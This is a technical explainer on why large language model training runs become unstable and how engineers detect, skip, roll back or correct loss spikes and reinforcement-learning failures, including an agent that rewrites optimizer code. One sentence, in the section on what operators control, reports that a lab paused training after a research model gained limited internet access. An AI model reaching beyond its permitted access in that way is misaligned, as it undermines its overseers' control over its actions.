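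These tests differ greatly from a production run, however. The researchers knew which fault to look for, made it much stronger than ordinary rounding, and had a healthy run for comparison. A developer training a frontier model usually has no such run, and the effective number of directions also changes during normal training. The results also don't contradict the K2 Team's finding, because a fault that accumulates over thousands of steps can leave an early trace, while a sudden spike may have no long build-up in the quantities that engineers record.

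### Skipping the step and retrying the data

If engineers cannot predict a spike, they can try to keep it from changing the weights. The Ling Team did this while training Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters, 28.8 billion of them active. Its procedure in *Every FLOP Counts* runs automatically:

1. Detect a spike in the loss and skip the weight update for that step.
2. Save the batch and mix its data back into later batches at random.
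3. If the spike persists on retrying, lower the learning rate for the affected step.

Retrying keeps the text that a plain skip would lose. Skipping also takes much less compute than a rollback, since the run loses only one step, while a K2-Horizon restart repeats up to 250.

A detector that monitors the loss may fire too late. The loss at a given step reflects weights that earlier updates have already changed, so the damaging update may already have been applied. This may explain why skipping batches did not work for Chen and colleagues.

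The Ling Team reports that the final run had no divergence, no wide spikes and no disruption to the balance of work across experts. The team compares loss curves with and without skipping and calls the method relatively effective. But the final run also normalized the output layer's weights, added z-loss to the router and used a loss term that balances the experts. The team credits the combination, so it is uncertain how much skipping contributed by itself.

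### Changing the recipe during the run

When restarting and skipping both fail, engineers can change the training recipe. Meta documented an early example in *OPT* (2022), which it published with the engineers' logbook from training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The run took two months on 992 GPUs, and hardware failures alone forced at least 35 manual restarts.

The loss also diverged several times. The engineers usually lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, choosing one where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activations in the last layer shrank. The loss scale is a factor by which the software multiplies the loss so that small gradients do not vanish in 16-bit arithmetic. The software cuts this factor when gradients overflow, so a collapsing scale was a sign of trouble. The engineers also lowered the gradient clipping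 limit from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried plain gradient descent in place of AdamW, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

Marin's 32-billion-parameter run three years later is a more complete example because Marin recorded each attempted fix and its outcome. The model had 64 layers and no query-key normalization. Its peak learning rate was 0.0007, nearly five times that of the K2 Team's 32B model.

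For about 70,000 steps, training went well, but the loss spiked more often than in Marin's earlier 8-billion-parameter run. When Marin's researchers posted the loss curve, some people said the run was doomed and others said the quick recoveries made the spikes acceptable, according to Marin's account from the time. The researchers leaned toward the second view, partly because the model was well ahead of their earlier models for the same amount of compute.

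They nevertheless added safeguards, one after another:

- **Tighter gradient clipping.** The gradient norm was usually about 0.2, and much larger values often came before a spike. At step 56,400 the team lowered the clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2. The spikes continued.
- **Clipping the update.** A jump in the size of AdamW's update always came before a jump in the gradient norm. From about step 72,200 the software limited any update more than two standard deviations above its average over the last 128 steps. This may have made the spikes milder. The team accidentally turned it off for several thousand steps between 74,000 and 80,000, which may have made the later trouble worse.
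- **Skipping steps.** On the advice of a researcher outside the project, the software then skipped unusually large updates altogether. This did not stop the spikes either.

Near step 80,000 the loss rose slightly. A jump of that size was unremarkable, but the loss did not return to its old level, which convinced the team that something was wrong with the run.

Marin first tried to save the run without changing the model. Its engineers rebuilt the optimizer's state offline, using update statistics from the last good checkpoint so that the clipping rule would have a valid history. Training was stable for a few thousand steps, and then the spikes returned. Next they replaced AdamW with Muon at a learning rate of 0.002. That run also looked healthy at first, but it spiked a little later than before, and its loss eventually rose steadily. Marin notes that it had not had time to tune Muon for this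 model.

The team went back to step 80,000 and added query-key normalization, keeping the weights and the optimizer's state and warming the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. The loss rose at first because the attention layers had not been trained with normalized queries and keys. Marin reported at the time that the loss caught up within 6.5 billion tokens (roughly 200 steps), and later gave the figure as about 10 billion (roughly 300 steps) in its retrospective. Both figures are well inside the new warmup. The spikes then disappeared.

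The sequence is good evidence that the problem was in the attention layers. Rebuilding the optimizer's state and replacing the optimizer each helped for a few thousand steps at most, while the model with query-key normalization trained for another 80,000 steps without spikes. But it does not show that a model of this size needs the normalization. Marin points out that Meta appears to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it and suggests that better hyperparameters might have been enough, though nobody tested a lower learning rate from the same checkpoint.

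Starting over with query-key normalization would have been a cleaner test, but it would have discarded 2.7 trillion tokens of training. Marin changed the existing run instead, partly because the worst outcome, another failed branch, would have wasted little training by comparison.

### Runs without spikes

Some developers report never needing to intervene in this way. Kimi K2's published loss curve has no spikes, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports none for three models. The largest has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained with Muon on 17 trillion tokens.

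The model's designers prioritized stability because they had limited time and compute. They used query-key normalization, gates on the attention outputs, extra normalization after each sub-layer, and embeddings scaled up by $\sqrt d$, as Takase and colleagues had recommended. The first six layers had no experts.

These precautions did not prevent all problems during development. Early runs of the large model had unstable routing, which the designers traced partly to the usual rule for balancing experts. Because its corrections have a fixed size, an expert 1% above its fair share gets the same one as an expert at double its share. The biases keep oscillating and never settle. The new rule scales the correction with the size of the imbalance:

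$$\Delta b_i=\lambda\tanh\!\Big(\kappa\,\frac{\bar n-n_i}{\bar n}\Big),\qquad \lambda=0.0005,\quad \kappa=2$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $\bar n$ is the average. An expert that receives twice the average has its bias lowered by about 0.0005, while one that receives 1% more than the average has it lowered by only 0.00001. The software also averages these corrections over successive steps.

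Sirovatka and colleagues also made two changes midway through the successful run, neither of them to rescue it. After 4.9 trillion tokens, they increased the batch from 12,288 to 16,384 sequences to improve throughput. Before the last phase, they changed how batches were filled. Long documents had been taking up many neighboring sequences, so individual batches were skewed toward one kind of text. The new method holds thousands of documents in a buffer and fills each sequence with pieces from randomly chosen ones.

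After the run switched to the new method, the gap between the loss on the worst part of a batch and the batch's average loss shrank by a factor of 4.2. The data mixture changed at the same time, so the production run doesn't show how much of the drop came from the method. In a small test, the method reduced the gap by 46% and made extreme gradient norms much rarer.

The report of zero spikes for Trinity Large is hard to compare with K2-Horizon's counts. The K2 Team's detector flags a loss about 0.06 nats above its baseline, a rise too small to notice on a plot of a whole run. By that standard, even the K2-Horizon model with the fewest spikes had 30, and Trinity Large may have had small fluctuations that the detector would count. Still, Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens without a large spike, which shows that a very large run can avoid the repeated rollbacks that the K2-Horizon flagship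 needed.

### Letting an AI agent change the optimizer

Every mid-run repair described so far depended on engineers who noticed a problem and thought of a fix. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave this work to an AI agent. They cite the learning-rate schedule that Meta's engineers wrote during the OPT run as an example of doing it by hand. In their system, OPAL, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 maintains two programs, which it can rewrite at any time during a single training run. One takes the measurements the agent chooses, and the other computes the weight updates.

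Some of the agent's changes address causes of instability that researchers have also found by other means. In a 162-million-parameter language model, the agent measured token-embedding entries of about 15, where neighboring BF16 values are 0.0625 apart. As the learning rate fell, rounding would have erased a growing share of each update. The agent switched only that matrix's running averages to FP32 and compensated for the rounding when it wrote the weights back. In an image model, it traced 17 of 18 gradient spikes to a single component and gave every matrix its own clipping limit, so that a spike in one matrix no longer shrank the updates to the others.

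Bai and colleagues also tested the agent against bad data. They trained an image classifier and replaced four stretches of its training data with random images and labels, without telling the agent. Test accuracy fell by 50 points in the first stretch and 66 in the second, about as much as with ordinary optimizers. In response, the agent wrote a rule that held back any batch whose loss was far above that of recent clean ones. Accuracy then fell by 12 points in the third stretch and did not fall in the fourth, while the clipped baselines lost 28 to 76 points in each.

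The agent therefore learned from two severe failures before it could prevent a third. That is reasonable in a small experiment, but a frontier developer would want to avoid the first failure.

The agent is also limited by its speed. If training pauses while the agent decides what to do, a run takes 1.3 to 4.4 times as long. If training continues, the run takes at most 14% longer, but in one language-model task the changes arrived a median of 65 steps after the agent began considering them. Half of the K2-Horizon flagship's phase-1 spikes were over within four steps, so an agent with that delay could not respond to them in time, though it could prepare for later ones.

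The improvements in ordinary training were modest but fairly consistent. On a 125-million-parameter Amharic language model, the standard recipe scored 83.48 bits per sentence, where lower is better, and the agent reached 81.11 starting from the same recipe. A conventional search over learning rates reached a slightly better 80.89, and the agent improved that recipe to 80.73. In an image-generation run, about 100 of the agent's decisions added $6.42 to roughly $510 of GPU rental.

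Most of the experiments ran only once, and the system does not yet support models split across many processors, which every large run needs. An agent's choices also make a run harder to reproduce, and the agent's reasoning can be wrong. In one log entry, the agent wrote, "My explanation from last time was wrong, so I'm raising the learning rate".

### What operators control

Engineers can stop a run at almost any moment, and they also do so for reasons other than instability. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

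Reversing a run is harder, because engineers can return only to states they have saved. The K2 Team deleted older checkpoints to save space, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. This is enough when a spike appears within a few hundred steps of its cause. When divergence is delayed, the damage may have begun before every recent checkpoint, and engineers can't tell from a normal loss which of the older ones are undamaged.

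The hardest decisions come after a run has stopped, when engineers must decide whether the spike matters, how far to roll back and whether to change the model. Logs can inform these decisions but not settle them. Marin's researchers received opposite advice about the same loss curve. The K2 Team found a workable rollback depth by trying several. Large teams can spread such decisions over many people, but according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), Marin had one full-time research engineer that summer, who kept the run going while working mostly on other projects.

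## Instability in reinforcement learning after pretraining

The spikes in Marin's run were visible in its loss curve. But most developers train their models further with reinforcement learning after pretraining, and in that stage a run can fail while its loss looks normal.

### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output. One step of GRPO, a widely used method, works like this:

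1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same task. The K2-Horizon flagship's training on office tasks used 32 attempts at each of 64 tasks.
2. A checker scores each attempt. On a math problem the score, or reward, is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get its advantage $A_i$. If two of eight attempts are correct, those two get +0.75 and the others −0.25.
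4. The update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the rest.

With $G$ attempts in a group and $p(y_{i,t})$ as the model's probability for token $t$ of attempt $i$, a basic form of the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\sum_t\ln p(y_{i,t})$$

The loss does not measure how well the model performs. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the loss can be close to zero whether the model solves 10% or 90% of its tasks. The model also generates its own training data, so a damaged model learns from worse attempts.

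Engineers monitor the average reward and the diversity of the output, which they measure with entropy, $H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability that the next token is $v$. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines a stable run as one in which reward and test scores improve steadily and measures such as entropy change smoothly.

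*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes two failures that a loss monitor would probably have missed, both in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In a healthy run, the reward stayed near 0.93. In one failing run, it dropped to roughly 0.4 without a large loss spike. In another, it fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, and the gradient norm spiked only later.

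Failures outside the model can corrupt the reward too. If three attempts succeed and the test environment crashes during the fourth, scoring the fourth as zero gives it an advantage of −0.75, even though it may have been correct. The K2 Team discards the whole group of attempts in such cases.

### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Fast generation software writes the attempts, and separate training software computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and sometimes use different precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The correction for this is the importance ratio

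$$\rho_t=\frac{p(y_t)}{q(y_t)}$$

where $p$ is the trainer's probability and $q$ the generator's. The training software multiplies each token's gradient by $\rho_t$.

An example with two possible tokens, A and B, shows why this matters. Suppose the generator gives A a probability of 0.60 and the trainer gives it 0.58. Every attempt earns a reward of 1, and the software does not subtract the average, so there is nothing to learn. The update should leave A's score alone on average. A sampled A pushes that score up by $1-0.58=0.42$, and a sampled B pushes it down by 0.58. The average push is

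$$0.60\times0.42-0.40\times0.58=+0.02$$

The update raises A for no reason. The importance ratios are 0.58/0.60 for A and 0.42/0.40 for B, and weighting by them gives $0.58\times0.42-0.42\times0.58=0$.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this false push "drift" and explain how it compounds. Each update moves the trainer toward the generator. The system then copies the trainer's new weights into the generator, which again differs from the trainer by a similar error, so the gap never closes and the model keeps moving. Subtracting the group's average reward shrinks the drift but does not remove it, because attempts that have started well tend to succeed, which gives their next tokens a positive expected advantage, while the expected advantage after a mistake is negative.

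The best evidence that mismatch can ruin a run by itself comes from the zero-mismatch study. It compared vLLM, a standard generator, with one built to reproduce the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. Both were tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. With vLLM, the training reward began to fall after step 280 and dropped from 0.574 to 0.255. With the exact generator, it reached 0.753.

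### Removing or correcting the mismatch

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attributed the mismatch to BF16 rounding and proposed using FP16, an older format. Both formats have 16 bits, but FP16 stores ten binary digits of the fraction instead of seven, so its values are eight times closer together. But FP16 cannot represent numbers above about 65,000, and it needs the loss scaling that Meta used for OPT. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

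One training experiment used 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should bring the model's accuracy on these problems close to 100%. In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Capping the importance ratio for each token delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82% and 88%. Discarding whole responses with large ratios kept training stable but slow, and accuracy reached 95%. In FP16, a simple method with uncapped ratios reached 99%.

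FP16 also helped a 14-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but Qi and colleagues acknowledge that its narrow range could cause overflows in much larger models. Some developers have moved to even coarser formats for speed. Xiaomi used the 8-bit format FP8 for both generation and training, according to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

Developers who keep the mismatch have to correct for it, and the exact ratio is risky because a few tokens can dominate the gradient. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ratio into the trainer's confidence $p$ and the actual disagreement $\varepsilon$:

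$$\rho=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

If $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 3, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with $p=0.99$ and 2.8 for one with $p=0.1$. A fixed cap of 2 would cut the uncertain token's weight but not the confident one's, even though the two programs disagree equally about both. Their method instead caps the ratio at $1+\lambda(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant, so that tokens with equal disagreement are treated the same. For all three mixture-of-experts models they trained, this method gave the highest average score on five math tests.

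Marek and Ryabinin's alternative, score centering, subtracts the average push under the generator's probabilities, which would be 0.02 in the two-token example. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with generators of increasingly coarse precision. With mild rounding, uncorrected training stayed stable for 800 steps and did as well as the corrected versions, so a small mismatch does not always destabilize training. With severe rounding, score centering did better than capped ratios.

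Score centering works less well when the generator's weights are out of date. Large systems often let generation continue while the trainer updates the model, so the attempts come from an older version. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) compared the two problems in a 600-million-parameter model that learned a number puzzle for 40 steps. Its accuracy on test puzzles, shown in the table, rose from 8.2% before training to 46.5% after training with an up-to-date generator in BF16.

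| Correction | Generator in FP8 | Generator with its starting weights throughout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped importance ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Rounding error stays about the same size throughout training, so subtracting its average effect is enough to correct for it. But with every update, the generator's weights lag further behind those of the model being trained, and the bias this lag leaves in one update enlarges the next lag. Li and colleagues therefore refresh the generator's weights once the importance ratios become too uneven to trust. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this prevented collapses that clipping the ratios did not.

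The K2 Team used simpler limits to train the K2-Horizon flagship, capping the importance ratio at 2.0 and dropping any attempt that contained a token from a model more than five versions old.

### Different experts in the two passes

Mixture-of-experts models amplify small numerical differences because a router either selects an expert or skips it. If two experts have almost the same score, a rounding error can determine which one processes the token. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes the open training software that the K2 Team built on, gives an example in which the generator uses experts 2 and 7 and the trainer uses experts 2 and 8. The gradient then adjusts expert 8, which was not used to generate the token.

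Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the router chooses different experts in training and inference. They generated answers to 2,048 math problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B and passed the same text through the training software. About 10% of the router decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The mismatch in probabilities was 2.4 times as large as in a comparable model without experts.

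Their remedy is rollout routing replay. The generator records which experts it chose for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones:

$$g_i=\frac{I_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\,e^{s_j}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the weight on expert $i$'s output, $s_i$ is the trainer's own router score, and $I_i$ is 1 if the generator chose expert $i$ and 0 otherwise. The router still receives a gradient through its scores. DeepSeek's Anticipatory Routing also stores routes in advance, but to interrupt loss spikes in pretraining.

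Replay halved the mismatch and slowed training by 3.45%. In one comparison, a GRPO run with no correction crashed at step 60, and one with capped importance ratios crashed at step 105. The run with replay completed all 180 steps, and its best average score on four math tests was 71.8, compared with 66.2 for capped ratios. From a different starting model, capped ratios also prevented a crash, and replay's advantage shrank to 1.5 points. On software repair tasks, the uncorrected run crashed after about 90 steps with a score of 31.8%, while the run with replay reached 38.6%.

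Zheng and colleagues, on Alibaba's Qwen team, got a different result with a model of the same size. When they used each batch for a single update, replay reduced the mismatch but did not improve the scores. Training without importance ratios collapsed quickly, with a sharp drop in entropy, and replay did not prevent this. Replay and clipping both became essential when they split each batch into several updates, because the later updates used attempts from an older version of the model.

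They suggest that the results disagree because Ma and colleagues' runs were short and used a BF16 generator, whereas the Qwen team's generator used FP8 and so had a larger mismatch to correct. Replay also introduces a bias while correcting another, because it trains the model on routes that the updated router might no longer choose. Measuring the mismatch does not reveal this new bias.

Work from 2026 has not settled how much replay helps. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important of the stability changes specific to mixture-of-experts models. *Relax* (2026), a report on another training system, found that replay reduced the mismatch by about 38%, but rewards followed the same path with and without it. Several recipes in Miles turn replay on, but the reference run for GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model, leaves it off.

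Newer methods try to limit the bias from old routes. *PR2* (2026) predicts how the router will change over the next few updates instead of replaying old choices exactly. *Router Drift Control* (2026) lets the current router choose, filters out attempts whose routes have changed too much, and caps importance ratios. The best approach probably depends on how old the attempts are, as the Qwen team's experiments suggest.

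### When the model stops exploring

Reinforcement learning can also fail when a model settles on one approach too early. Suppose a model has two ways to start a solution and picks each half the time. Among eight attempts, the chance of seeing the second at least once is 99.6%. If early rewards happen to favor the first and training raises its probability to 99%, that chance falls to 7.7%. The model then rarely tries the second method, so training has little chance to reinforce it, even if it works better on harder problems. Once all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

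This loop is called entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces it mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Each update makes these tokens more likely and the alternatives less likely. In a run logged in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring. If those figures are in nats per token, the total over a 1,000-token response fell from 188 to 70 nats, so the range of responses the agent was likely to write shrank enormously.

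Mismatch between the generator and the trainer can contribute to the collapse. Developers often stop the generator from drawing very unlikely tokens, which makes its output less varied than the trainer's probabilities imply. As the model drifts toward such a generator, its own output becomes less varied. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) tested this link in 35 runs of a 2-billion-parameter model under 13 different training rules. The drift calculated from the first 15 steps had a correlation of 0.97 with the rate of entropy change over the same steps.

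The obvious remedies are unreliable. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that generating at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, delays the collapse but does not prevent it. Another common remedy is to add a small entropy bonus to the objective, as the K2 Team did for two of the flagship's five specialist runs. However, too much entropy makes the output incoherent.

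More recent methods act only when entropy leaves a healthy range. *STARE* (2026) reweights the tokens that affect entropy most and uses a target entropy level to set how strongly it intervenes. It kept models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters stable for thousands of steps and scored 4% to 8% higher than competing methods on a math competition. *Long-MDR* (2026) treats falling entropy as a collapse only if the reward has also stopped improving, since a model that has found a good method should become more certain. When it detects a collapse, it rolls back to a checkpoint from before the collapse began and resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

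The K2 Team used a different remedy on K2-Horizon's 0.9B model, alternating between math and code training. When the team applied its math training recipe to a checkpoint from late in the stage that follows pretraining, entropy collapsed and performance fell. It then trained the model on math, code, math and code in turn, and math performance began to improve again after the coding stage. The team does not explain why, but coding probably rewarded different ways of writing and so restored some of the variety that math training had removed. The team also does not compare this sequence with an entropy bonus or a lower learning rate, so the case supports the claim that alternation can work, but not that it is the best remedy.

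The flagship's office-task training illustrates healthy narrowing. The share of tasks solved in a single attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, so the model became more consistent. The share solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose, from 90.7% to 98.1%. If the model had only become more certain of its old methods, only the single-attempt share would have risen.

### Few tests on very large models

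Controlled comparisons of these remedies have been run only on models of up to around 30 billion parameters, partly because they take so much compute. Zheng and colleagues' experiments used five to six GPU-hours per update and hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours in total, on a model with only 3 billion active parameters.

One of the few public comparisons at a much larger size comes from Ring-1T, a trillion-parameter model. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) reports that both the gradient norm and the mismatch grew rapidly under ordinary GRPO. IcePop, which ignores tokens whose importance ratio falls outside a set range, largely removed the mismatch and stabilized training. The range was 0.5 to 5 in a pilot on a 16.8-billion-parameter model. The comparison supports the mismatch explanation at the trillion-parameter size but does not show whether FP16 or routing replay would have worked as well.

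The K2-Horizon flagship's runs are less informative about causes because they combined several safeguards. They were also too short to show problems that take thousands of updates to develop. The search specialist's reward stopped improving after 20 steps, and the tool-use specialist trained for about 100. Outsiders cannot check whether the remedies that work in small models also work in closed laboratories' largest runs.

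## Whether spikes and restarts change what a model learns

A run that recovers from a spike or restarts from an earlier checkpoint often ends with an ordinary loss, but it may still produce a different model than it otherwise would have. A spike can leave damage that later training does not repair, and a rollback can put training on a different path. Either event might also change behavior that the loss does not measure, such as which requests the model refuses. Researchers have studied damage from spikes in a few large runs, and differences between training paths mostly in small models. They have hardly studied the effects on behavior.

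### Damage from long spikes

The Ling Team's *Every FLOP Counts* reports that wide spikes sometimes pushed benchmark results close to random guessing, while narrow ones had little effect. The team gives no scores and does not say whether the affected models would have recovered with more training. It explains that the abrupt gradients of a wide spike can upset the balance of tokens among the experts, and this imbalance then spreads the damage through the model.

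Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM360 K2*, saw a similar pattern while training K2-65B, an earlier open model from the project that also produced K2-Horizon. They call the harmless spikes benign and the destructive ones malignant. In their explanation, a benign spike usually comes with a very large gradient, which gradient clipping cuts to a norm of 1.0, so the weights change little. A malignant spike can last more than 100 steps, and some of its gradients are small enough to pass through unclipped.

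That account is plausible but incomplete. With AdamW, clipping mainly protects the optimizer's running averages from a single extreme gradient. It cannot prevent the averages from gradually filling with gradients from a damaged model during a long spike.

K2-65B had two malignant spikes. Its developers rolled back both times, but they also continued training the spiked branches and published the resulting checkpoints. According to the model card (LLM360, 2024), the first spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. Restarting from checkpoint 160 returned training to normal but left the model vulnerable, and the new branch had a second spike at checkpoint 186 that lasted about 8 checkpoints.

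The main stage of training covered 1.4 trillion tokens and had 360 checkpoints, spaced about 3.9 billion tokens, or roughly 930 steps, apart. At that spacing, the first spike spanned about 130 billion tokens, or 32,000 steps. Liu and colleagues write that they let training continue for only "a few steps" after each spike, which is hard to reconcile with the model card. If the card is right, the first branch did not recover even after training on nearly a tenth as many tokens as the main stage.

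These checkpoints are unusually useful for measuring damage from a spike. LLM360's *K2 Spike 1* (2024) lists ten from the first spiked branch, every second checkpoint from 160 to 178, and LLM360 uploaded a normal checkpoint to match each one. The developers had divided the data into a fixed sequence of chunks, so both checkpoints in a pair probably trained on the same text, and a researcher could compare them on any test. LLM360 links to its own evaluation logs, but no outside group appears to have published an analysis of the pairs.

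K2-65B is indirect evidence that a rollback can prevent visible damage. It matched Llama 2 70B, a Meta model of similar size, on standard benchmarks with about 35% less training compute, but nobody knows how it would have scored without the two spikes.

Evidence from runs that kept their spikes is rarer, but small models provide some. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size that differed only in their random seeds. Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, finished with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Those two runs also had loss spikes and sudden drops in accuracy.

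The weights of the two runs began to develop differently from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues recorded statistics of the weights at every checkpoint and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. The other eight runs of that size passed through the states in order. The two outliers skipped a state as the singular values of their weight matrices became more spread out, and later returned to an earlier state. The spread then collapsed as accuracy dropped sharply. A problem in the weights may therefore have caused the spikes and, independently of them, lowered accuracy.

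### Spikes that may help

Some researchers argue that a spike can improve a network. Their main example is the catapult mechanism, which Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues described in 2020. At a learning rate somewhat above the usual stability limit, the loss rises sharply, then falls as the weights move into a flatter region where that learning rate is stable.

A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Its output is $f=uv$, the target is zero and the loss is $\tfrac12f^2$. Let $\lambda=u^2+v^2$, which equals the curvature of the loss once $f$ reaches zero. One step of gradient descent on both weights gives

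$$f_{t+1}=f_t\,\big(1-\eta\lambda_t+\eta^2f_t^2\big),\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\eta f_t^2\,(4-\eta\lambda_t)$$

When $f$ is small, the first equation is the same as for a quadratic loss, so $f$ grows whenever $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2. But here the growth of $f$ reduces $\lambda$, as long as $\eta\lambda$ is below 4.

Suppose the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, the curvature $\lambda$ is 30 and the output $f$ is 0.1, so that $\eta\lambda=3$. The output roughly doubles and changes sign at each of the first few steps, and the loss rises from 0.005 to about 40 by the seventh. By then $f$ is large enough to reduce the curvature quickly. Two steps later $\lambda$ is about 2.6, and at step 16 the loss drops below its starting value. The network ends in a region with less than a tenth of the original curvature. If $\eta\lambda$ had started above 4, the curvature would have grown as well, and training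 would have diverged.

Lewkowycz and colleagues solved a wider version of this model and compared its predictions with the behavior of ordinary networks. They often found the best performance at learning rates in the catapult range. In 2023, Libin Zhu and colleagues presented evidence that many loss spikes in small-batch training are catapults. In their experiments, smaller batches produced more of these spikes and better test results. They attribute the improvement to the network's features becoming more closely aligned with the input directions that matter for the task.

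*Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* (2023) found the same movement during spikes. The weights first moved toward a sharper region with lower loss, then toward a flatter one after the loss jumped. The loss then fell much faster than it had from the same level early in training. This suggests that a network can keep much of what it has learned through a short spike, even while its loss is as high as it was early in training.

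These results only weakly support leaving spikes alone in a large language model. The theory concerns plain gradient descent, while large runs use AdamW or Muon. The experiments mostly measured how well small networks generalize from a limited training set. A language model sees much of its pretraining text only once, so better generalization helps it less. A catapult also ends quickly on its own, unlike the long spikes in K2-65B. Spikes can harm even small networks, as the drop in accuracy in the Slingshot experiments showed.

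Engineers can find it hard to tell a useful spike from a harmful one in time to act on it. Bai and colleagues, who showed how Adam's delayed second moment can cause spikes, classify the spikes they saw in transformers as neutral, benign, malignant or catastrophic. They think engineers should decide from context whether to suppress a spike, and they call distinguishing the types precisely an open problem.

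### Runs that differ only in their seed

Even a run with no spikes produces just one of many models the same recipe could have produced. The PolyPythias runs show how much those models can differ. Each run took 143,000 steps and saw about 300 billion tokens from the same collection of English text. Each run's seed set its starting weights and how the software shuffled and packed documents into batches.

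Average accuracy was much the same across seeds, apart from the two outliers, but the individual answers were not. van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of each run with those of a reference run of the same size, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that agree only by chance. Kappa stayed at about 0.5 from roughly step 10,000 until the end of training. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose different answers on 37.5% of the questions, although their total scores are nearly equal.

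Part of this disagreement must come from how weak the models are. A model with 14 million parameters guesses on many questions, and two models that guess will often disagree. Stronger models can't disagree as much, since two models that each answer 90% of a test correctly must agree on at least 80% of it. The largest PolyPythias models have about one-thousandth as many parameters as the K2-Horizon flagship, so the kappa of 0.5 probably overstates the disagreement between frontier models on easy questions. It may be a better estimate of their disagreement on questions near the limit of their ability.

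The models' internal representations varied less across seeds than their answers did. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places, from the models' hidden states. The classifiers' scores followed nearly the same course across seeds, so models that gave different answers had learned similar things about language.

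Little public evidence exists for larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds, on 210 billion tokens each, but that group has not released the checkpoints. Training ten copies of a frontier model would be far too expensive.

A new seed is also a much bigger change than a rollback, which keeps the checkpoint's weights. The closest comparison in PolyPythias is a few extra 160-million-parameter runs, some of which vary only the data order and others only the starting weights. Comparing these runs could show how much of the disagreement comes from the starting weights, which a rollback never changes.

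### Branches from one checkpoint

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, ran an experiment that looks much more like a rollback. They trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different random data orders and image distortions. They then asked whether the two finished networks, with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, lie in the same low-error region. To find out, they mixed the two sets of weights in every proportion and measured the error $\mathcal E$ of each mixture:

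$$\text{barrier}=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\mathcal E\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\frac{\mathcal E(W_1)+\mathcal E(W_2)}{2}$$

A barrier near zero means that every mixture works about as well as the two networks, and anything below two percentage points counted as no barrier. When the copies separated at the start of training, most mixtures did badly. ResNet-20 sorts small photographs into ten classes with an error of about 8%. Its worst mixtures did no better than random guessing, which has an error of 90%, so the barrier was about 80 points.

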